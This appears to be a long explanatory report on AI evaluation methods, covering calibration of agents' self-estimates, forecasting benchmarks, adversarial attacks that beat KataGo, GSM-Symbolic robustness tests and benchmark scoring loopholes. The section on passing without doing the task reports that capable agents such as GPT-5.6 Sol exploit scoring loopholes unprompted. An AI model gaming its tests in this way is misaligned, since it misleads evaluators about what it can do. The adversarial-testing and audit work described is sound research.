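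Agents' estimates partway through a task show that a small calibration gap doesn't mean an agent can tell which runs will succeed. Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The halfway estimate was only 10 points above the actual success rate. But the estimates fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on those it failed, and the AUROC at halfway was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its confidence fell in 97% of the runs, so a user who stopped the agent whenever that happened would have stopped most of the runs that were going to succeed.

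Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5, at a little over twice the cost. For the GPT model, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by the same amount. For the other two models tested, the estimates fell more for bad fixes than for good ones, which is what a user wants. With 100 tasks, though, this difference could be due to chance.

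Both studies used models that are now out of date, and stronger models may judge their own work better. But Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models usually weren't better at predicting their own performance, so we can't assume that this ability has improved along with benchmark scores.

### Questions that have no answer yet

In forecasting tests, a system estimates the probability of events that haven't happened yet. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Nobody can leak the answers, and the scoring heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

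A forecasting test works only if its questions are about events that have not happened yet. Some papers have claimed that models beat the best human forecasters on questions about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports distrust of these claims, because a model's searches can turn up information about what happened.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects two kinds of question. Epoch AI explains that "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish forecasts, while a program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes the main score as a version of the Brier score on which a forecaster who always gives even odds gets 50% and one with perfect foresight gets 100%.

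In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. "Indistinguishable" means that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy was equal.

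The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable over time and planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

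Market questions have another weakness, because forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. A program that repeated a well-calibrated price would be well calibrated even if it had no other information about the event. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters improved on the price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on market questions is less impressive as a result, since both may owe much of their accuracy to the market.

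Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same months. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus reported that in its tournament that spring, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals on 99 questions (95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. The teams' forecasts were mostly medians of their members' forecasts. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

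On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and says that the agents are still sometimes too confident.

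These results are good evidence that AI systems can put sensible probabilities on events a few months away, but weaker evidence that an individual model can. Cassi's system has several models forecast each question and another model combine their reasoning, and averaging several forecasts can remove some overconfidence even if each model remains overconfident. Forecasting also tests uncertainty about the world rather than about a system's own abilities, so a system might correctly predict that an election will be close and still misjudge whether it can fix a bug.

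### What this adds to a claim of capability

Calibration can't replace a measure of how much a system can do, because a weak model can be perfectly calibrated. A model that gets 10% of its answers right and assigns each one 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A stronger model that gets 90% right but assigns every answer 100% confidence has an error of 10 points. AA-Omniscience found this kind of mismatch in real models in 2025. MiniMax M2 did well on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability but badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite.

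Poor calibration can also be easy to fix. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates using the known results, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 without changing the model. Rescaling can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the estimates in the same order. A developer who reports a low calibration error may only have rescaled the estimates, so the AUROC, which measures discrimination, is usually more informative.

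This kind of correction also works only for tasks similar to those in the record. Suppose somebody has corrected an agent's estimates on tasks where it succeeds 35% of the time, and it then gets an unfamiliar kind of task where it succeeds only 10%. If its estimates stay around 35%, they are now 25 percentage points too high. Nobody has a record for the new kind of task, so users depend on the agent to notice that it is less likely to succeed. A high score on familiar tasks doesn't show that an agent can do this. The ability also helps in long projects, where an agent must notice its errors before it can repair them.

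Forecasting is an early test of whether such judgment carries over. An ordinary question might be whether a party will win an election, and a conditional one how likely a stock market crash would be if that party won. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the author thought AI systems were probably still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, though they had caught up on ordinary ones.

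## Searching for failures on purpose

Nearly all the scores so far measure a model $M$'s average-case performance, which is how well it does on a typical mix of tasks. This is the generality $E_G(M)$ defined earlier. The model's worst-case performance, $\min_t f_M(t)$, is its lowest result on any single permitted task $t$.

A random sample of tasks is a poor way to measure the worst case. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of problem, which makes up one in 10,000 problems. A random test of 1,000 problems has about a 90% chance of including none of that kind, so the model could easily score 100%.

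In an adversarial test, researchers deliberately look for a system's failures. They may train an opponent to beat the system, or change a question in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. They can also attack the test itself by trying to pass it without doing the task.

### An opponent that beats KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and is far better than the best human professionals.

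In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also query KataGo's neural network for the move it would play in any position. The attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

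The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead at future moves). It tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and KataGo then had fewer points under the scoring rules it used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

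They repeated the training against this repaired KataGo and got an attacker that uses a different trick. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed and lures KataGo into surrounding the group with a ring. Then it slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Its forecasts in these games were much worse than in games against itself, so good calibration in ordinary play doesn't guarantee good calibration against an opponent that is looking for mistakes.

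The second attacker also beats KataGo without the passing rule, even when KataGo looks far ahead:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had gone wrong and let it examine a billion continuations, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

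The attacker isn't good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up with a beginner's rank. Skill at Go can't be a single quantity, because a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional.

### People learn the trick

Another member of the team, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

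Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, without any training against them. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. Human players have since used the ring trick against several other programs.

A human who played at KataGo's usual level would see the danger to the ring at once, and Wang and colleagues think that somebody with a few months' experience might see it too. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that no strong human player has. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

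### Three attempts at a defence

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

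*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had had much more practice, along with two others. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the defender trained against a series of new attackers. The third replaced KataGo's kind of neural network, which some people suspected processed groups of stones too locally to evaluate large rings. The new Go program used a vision transformer instead, and it won two of three games against professionals.

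A newly trained attacker got the following results against each defence, with the defender examining 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different kind of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an attacker that uses an unrelated trick. KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. This attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 positions per move, but it did worse against deeper search.

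The defences helped. Attacks took more computing power, and each defended program learned to beat the particular attackers it had trained against. But each still lost to variations that look minor to people, who find one kind of ring about as easy to handle as another. KataGo seems to have learned a list of dangerous shapes without the general idea that connects them. These tests stop at May 2024, so later versions may have learned that idea.

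A program without such gaps should be relatively easy to build for Go, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program trains against an opponent in every practice game. Since gaps were found even in Go, it is risky to assume that a language model with a high average score has none, although the Go results can't show which gaps it has.

### Changing the numbers

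Researchers can look for failures in a language model's arithmetic by taking a problem it solves and changing details that don't affect the method. The variants require the same reasoning as the original, whereas GSM1k used entirely new problems. This tests robustness, one of the checks on Melanie Mitchell's list.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems and tested 25 models. In another version, they added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

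These are some of the results:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning. The evidence for the two kinds of change differs a lot, so they need separate treatment.

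Changing the names and numbers had small effects on most models, and many of these effects could be due to chance. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the drop is less than two standard errors. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested the differences for all 25 models for statistical significance and found none for 21 of them. Three of the others did worse on the variants and one did better. The combined results gave weak evidence of a decline.

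Mirzadeh and colleagues had instead tested whether each model's average score across the 50 sets of variants differed from its original score, and for most models the difference was significant. But that test treats the original score as exact, although it too comes from only 100 answers, so a model that got a few of them right by luck would seem to have declined. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions, and say that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point.

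The variants were also a bit harder. The paper's example is about a child with 62 toys, but the template for that problem calls for between 100 and 500. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that, for this template, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through addition errors, even if it set up every sum correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found two other models nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits, so the effect must vary between models.

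Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did a better analysis in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They ran 20 of the models again and compared each original problem with its own variants, to account for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, and we would expect only about one by chance, so some of them really were sensitive to the changes. But the variants had larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats they tried. The remaining evidence shows a weakness in a few small models from 2024 or earlier, which is a poor basis for a conclusion about language models in general.

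### Adding a remark that doesn't matter

The drops from irrelevant remarks are far too large to be due to chance, and ICLR Blogposts found them significant for every model. But the remarks may not really be irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the problems with irrelevant remarks, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. On these, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the remarks as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

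The remark "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" passed the filter because the question was about a later period. A remark that 3 of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers" didn't pass, because it plausibly changes his total. If a model adjusts the total, it has understood the remark, and the mistake is in the answer key.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* presents this as evidence that the old findings no longer describe leading models. The result for GPT-4o suggests otherwise, because its drop also vanished on the filtered problems even though the version tested was the one current when the original paper came out. Progress since 2024 can't explain that, so the difference must come from the choice of remarks.

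This doesn't completely rule out the weakness. With 117 problems and a score near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of 3. The filter is a bigger worry. If the same remarks mislead both GPT-5.5 and the models under test, GPT-5.5 will label those remarks ambiguous and throw out the problems that expose the weakness. Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drop was still close to zero, but Opus 4.6 is also a language model and could be misled in the same way. Apple's remarks may also have been better than the machine-written ones. Its remark that some kiwis were small, for example, would surely not change most people's count.

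Giving schoolchildren the same problems could be an easy way to settle whether the model or the wording is at fault. If nearly all of them ignore a remark that trips up the model, the model is at fault. If half of them subtract the small kiwis, the problem is badly worded.

### A hostile test with faults of its own

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds failed, however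 much computing they could use.

Some of the puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out, so failing those puzzles doesn't show that the models only appeared to reason. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their agent have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. Six pairs can't do this in a boat that holds three people. If the scorer accepts only a valid list of crossings, it marks every answer to such a puzzle as a failure, including the correct answer that the puzzle is impossible.

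Critics also objected that long solutions may not fit into a model's answer. If a model can write 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text it produces one at a time) and each move takes ten, it has room for 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191), so the model would score zero with 13 or more disks even if it knew the method perfectly.

Output limits may not explain the whole collapse. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* notes that the models wrote much less when the puzzles became too hard, whereas a model that had run out of space would have written up to the limit. But a model might also stop early because it predicted that the full list would be too long.

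Even without a limit, a long list of moves tests accuracy as much as reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, finishes the puzzle about 36% of the time ($0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$). Many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake along the way. To find out whether a model knows the method, a tester could ask for a short program that prints the moves, then run it.

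The models are now out of date, but other testers could easily repeat the mistake. A tester who wants to find failures will tend to find them, and has little reason to check whether each one is the system's fault. Before the test, someone should have solved every puzzle within the same length limits.

### Passing without doing the task

A tester can also attack the scoring. The simplest way is to run an agent that does nothing and see what score it gets.

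*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports an audit of tests for AI agents. The audit found that τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes, so an agent that did nothing could still score points. It also found that SWE-bench Verified had too few checks to catch every wrong fix. Such faults made agents look better or worse than they were by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent with a true success rate of 20% could appear to have one of 40%.

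An agent can pass some tests by doing nothing. Suppose a test has 100 refund requests, and in 30 of them the customer isn't entitled to a refund, so the company's records should stay unchanged. If the scorer checks only the records, an agent that never replies gets 30%. A real agent that scores 50% may be worse than it looks, because some of its successes could be requests it failed to understand. Subtracting 30 from 50 wouldn't give its true score, since it could also have failed some of those 30 requests, for example by paying a refund it shouldn't have. It is better to report separate scores for requests that should be refunded and requests that shouldn't.

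The paper also presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for people who build these tests. The guidelines draw on their authors' experience of building benchmarks, a survey of best practices and previously reported faults. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test with especially complicated scoring, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Even after the checklist was published, OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro found many more faulty tasks.

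Tests of this kind used to need a person to look for the loopholes. Capable agents now find them without being asked, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited them so often that its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. A loophole that slightly raised every agent's score in 2024 may therefore favour the strongest agents today. An agent that does nothing won't reveal such loopholes, so testers also need to tell a strong agent to get the highest score by any means and read what it did.

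A successful attack on the scoring undermines any claim based on the score, but it isn't evidence that the system lacks the ability. The agents that got credit for empty responses on τ-bench might have handled those requests well under a better scorer.

### What a failed search is worth

A single reproducible failure disproves the claim that a system never fails at something, while no number of successes can prove it. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such questions ($3/1000$), but this bound doesn't apply to questions chosen to make it fail.

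A search that finds no failures supports a claim only in proportion to the effort put into it. Tseng and colleagues, for example, trained a new attacker for about 1,400 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day) against a program they had defended for nine rounds. The attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096, and more training no longer helped. Another attacker also failed against deep search. But the attacker from the ninth round, which had much more training, won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move, so the two weaker attackers' results did not show that the program was safe when it searched deeply.

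The testers' access to a system also affects how much a failed search shows. The attackers that beat KataGo could query its network without limit. Without that access, an attacker won only a few games in a hundred against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although human experts later showed that Leela Zero had the same weakness. Outsiders who test a commercial language model through an API are closer to the second case, so their failure to find a gap is weaker evidence than the company's own failure would be. A report of a failed search should therefore state how long the testers searched, which methods they used and what access they had.

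A failure limits a claim of general capability more when it recurs often and in many forms. General capability doesn't require perfection, and a model that gets one strange question wrong once may only have slipped. The ring trick is more serious because it works repeatedly, in many versions, against a program that has had thousands of chances to learn from it.

People fail adversarial tests too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but we don't conclude that people can't see. People can also make arithmetic mistakes or miscopy a number when they solve the same problem with different numbers, as an ICLR Blogposts article points out. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect the scores of a schoolchild with real understanding to vary so much when only the names change, but they gave no results for schoolchildren.

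The Go studies are stronger on this point, because people did play against the attacker, and even a novice beat it. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because the attacker had trained against KataGo, not against people. Nobody can search for a professional's weaknesses by playing millions of games against them while their play stays fixed. Such a search might reveal unknown human blind spots. However, a person who lost to the ring trick once could have it explained in a minute and would be unlikely to fall for it again, whereas KataGo practised against it for over a year and still lost to new versions.

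## Whether different tests measure one ability

A model may do well on many different tests because it has one broad ability that helps with all of them. Scores can also rise together because the tests share a format, or because the developers of the better models spent more on everything. Psychologists worked on telling these explanations apart long before language models existed.

### Abilities and methods in one table

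In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two measures of the same ability should correlate highly even if the methods differ, and more highly than measures of different abilities, even those that share a method.

Suppose someone tests a large number of models on arithmetic and geography, once with multiple-choice questions and once with small projects. These are invented correlations between the scores:

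| | Geography, multiple choice | Arithmetic, project | Geography, project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Geography, multiple choice | | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic, project | | | 0.70 |

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four independent causes explain the differences between models' scores on each test. General ability accounts for 10% of the variance, skill in the subject for 20%, skill with the format for 60% and chance for 10%. The correlation between two tests is then the sum of the shares they have in common. Arithmetic and geography tests that are both multiple choice share general ability and format, so they correlate at 0.70 ($0.10 + 0.60$). Two arithmetic tests in different formats share general ability and subject, so they correlate at only 0.30 ($0.10 + 0.20$).

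A researcher who used only multiple-choice tests would see the 0.70 correlation and might conclude that one strong ability explains performance in both subjects. The best check for a general ability is the correlation between tests that differ in both subject and method, which is 0.10.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that two old OpenAI models often repeated the question instead of answering it. Doing so would lower a model's scores in every subject. If only some models in a sample do this, the subjects will look more closely related than they are.

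### One factor across many models

In factor analysis, researchers look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many test scores. The simplest version is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a list of one model's scores, $f$ is its values on the hidden factors, $L$ is how strongly each factor affects each test, and $e$ is whatever the factors don't explain.

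*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies of this kind. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though the fit was below the usual standard in social science. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. They first grouped the tests by a theory of human abilities, but that didn't fit. They then found a statistical model that did fit, with one factor that affected every test and explained 65.6% of the variance in scores, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They called the large factor "Artificial General Ability".

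Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a general factor exists in the statistical sense. However, most of Ilić and Gignac's scores came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Without a second testing method, we can't tell from their data how much of the factor is skill with multiple choice.

### Splitting the factor

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size, the number of parameters. Kearns tested this using the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

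Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several hidden capabilities and these produce the scores. The relation between capability and score is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the mix of capabilities that a set of questions draws on, $\beta$ is the set's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. The constant $c$ is the score from guessing, for example 0.5 when there are two options.

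An ordinary factor analysis of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests share. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

The thesis's own comparisons don't support that very well. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. So the curve must have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in that factor.

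The three new factors may also reflect a single ability tested at three levels of difficulty. One mainly affects simple tasks such as counting and reading tables, the next mainly affects spotting sarcasm and judging causes by common sense, and the last affects tasks that take several steps of reasoning, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. Three separate abilities could also produce this pattern.

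A better check is whether the estimated capabilities predict scores on a test that wasn't used to estimate them. Kearns hid one set of questions at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18 sets. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden set to estimate how those capabilities affect scores on it, and predicted the highest 20%. The mean squared error, on rescaled scores, was 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, 1.47 for an existing method by Ruan and colleagues, and 1.16 for Kearns's method. Ruan's method treats all variation in the scores as capability, whereas Kearns's allows for variation specific to a particular test.

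On average, both methods clearly beat size alone. The difference between them could easily be luck ($p = 0.64$). Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Most of its lead comes from one set, which asks when someone was free to do something. Without that set, its average error is 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the other method.

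All 19 sets are multiple choice and come from the same collection, so this prediction only covers similar tests. We can't infer from it whether the capabilities would predict success on a long project.

### A general factor without a general ability

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Model size could similarly make scores on different tests correlate. Larger models have usually also had more training text and computing power, so adjusting for the number of parameters does not easily separate these causes. The 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data could still reflect computing power, better training text or a later release date.

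Shared training targets would also make scores on different tests correlate. If some developers train for all the popular benchmarks and others train for none, the first group's models will score higher on mathematics, law and coding, even if practice in one subject doesn't improve performance in the others.

The results also depend on which models are included. Many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals, so 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 people would. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes so fast that researchers may not find the same factors twice.

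A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one of them has a general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each model has some of them. Every test draws on 500 skills chosen at random, so any two tests share about 250. Their scores will correlate at about $250/500 = 0.5$, and a factor analysis will produce a strong general factor, although no model has a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human intelligence over a century ago. Freiesleben notes that most psychologists accept the general factor as a coherent summary of how abilities correlate among people, but still debate whether it is real.

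Unlike people, models can be copied, so researchers can train a copy of a model only on coding and see whether its scores in law or geography change. If those scores rise, something in that model carries over between subjects. If only coding improves, the general factor across models probably comes from how developers build them.

The factor is still useful for prediction. Someone who knows a new model's scores on ten benchmarks can make a good guess at its score on an eleventh if the developer built the model much like those in the sample. The guess is least reliable for a model with unusual training.

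### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues start from the test questions instead of the correlations between test scores. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. It has 18 scales, each with descriptions and examples for the levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge.

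The other two scales cover reasons for difficulty that have little to do with ability. Atypicality is how unlikely a question, or one like it, is to have appeared online or in textbooks, which is meant to detect answers from memory. Volume is based on how long a competent person would need to answer. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill with numbers. A separate rating records how hard a question is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

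In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be rated level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning with quantities.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The match between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Then 15 language models answered the questions.

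Zhou and colleagues find a model's level on a scale by plotting its success rate against the demand on that scale and locating the point where it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon works the same way, with human working time in place of the demand level. Zhou and colleagues leave out any question that makes a higher demand on another scale, because a model might fail it for that reason instead. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. It answered 62% of them correctly, and its level was 4.3.

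Adding thousands of copies of the hardest questions would push the model's average below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its overall level of 4.3. Unlike a factor, the overall level also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

Comparing a model's levels on 18 scales with a question's demands on the same scales can show why the model is likely to fail. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model would probably fail because it has too little of the second ability, though it has more than enough of the other three.

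### What the profiles show about tests with the same name

Many benchmarks turned out to measure something other than what their makers intended. A set of questions from the Chinese civil service exam is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also demands a lot on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks about time and dates cover too narrow a range of difficulty to separate a good model from a very good one well.

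Differences in difficulty can also make two tests of the same ability seem to give conflicting results. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a harder one. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), this resolves the long debate over whether AI can reason, because the two sides were using tests of different difficulty. Difficulty probably explains some of the conflicting results, but it wouldn't explain why a model fails when someone changes a question without making it harder, if the failure is real.

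The models' levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Models that reason before answering had higher levels in logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and understanding minds. Only about 300 questions tested understanding minds, so that result is the least certain. The models are now old (the strongest in the preprint was OpenAI's o1), but these differences are evidence against a single ability, since a change in training improved some levels much more than others.

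### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small program for each model that takes a question's 18 demands and its guessing rating, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. They tested the programs on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. The results are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

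| What the program had to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

AUROC measures how well a program separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. A model's average score can't separate them, because it gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on unfamiliar ones.

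Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones, so Microsoft may have reported AUROC as accuracy. The two measures aren't interchangeable. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

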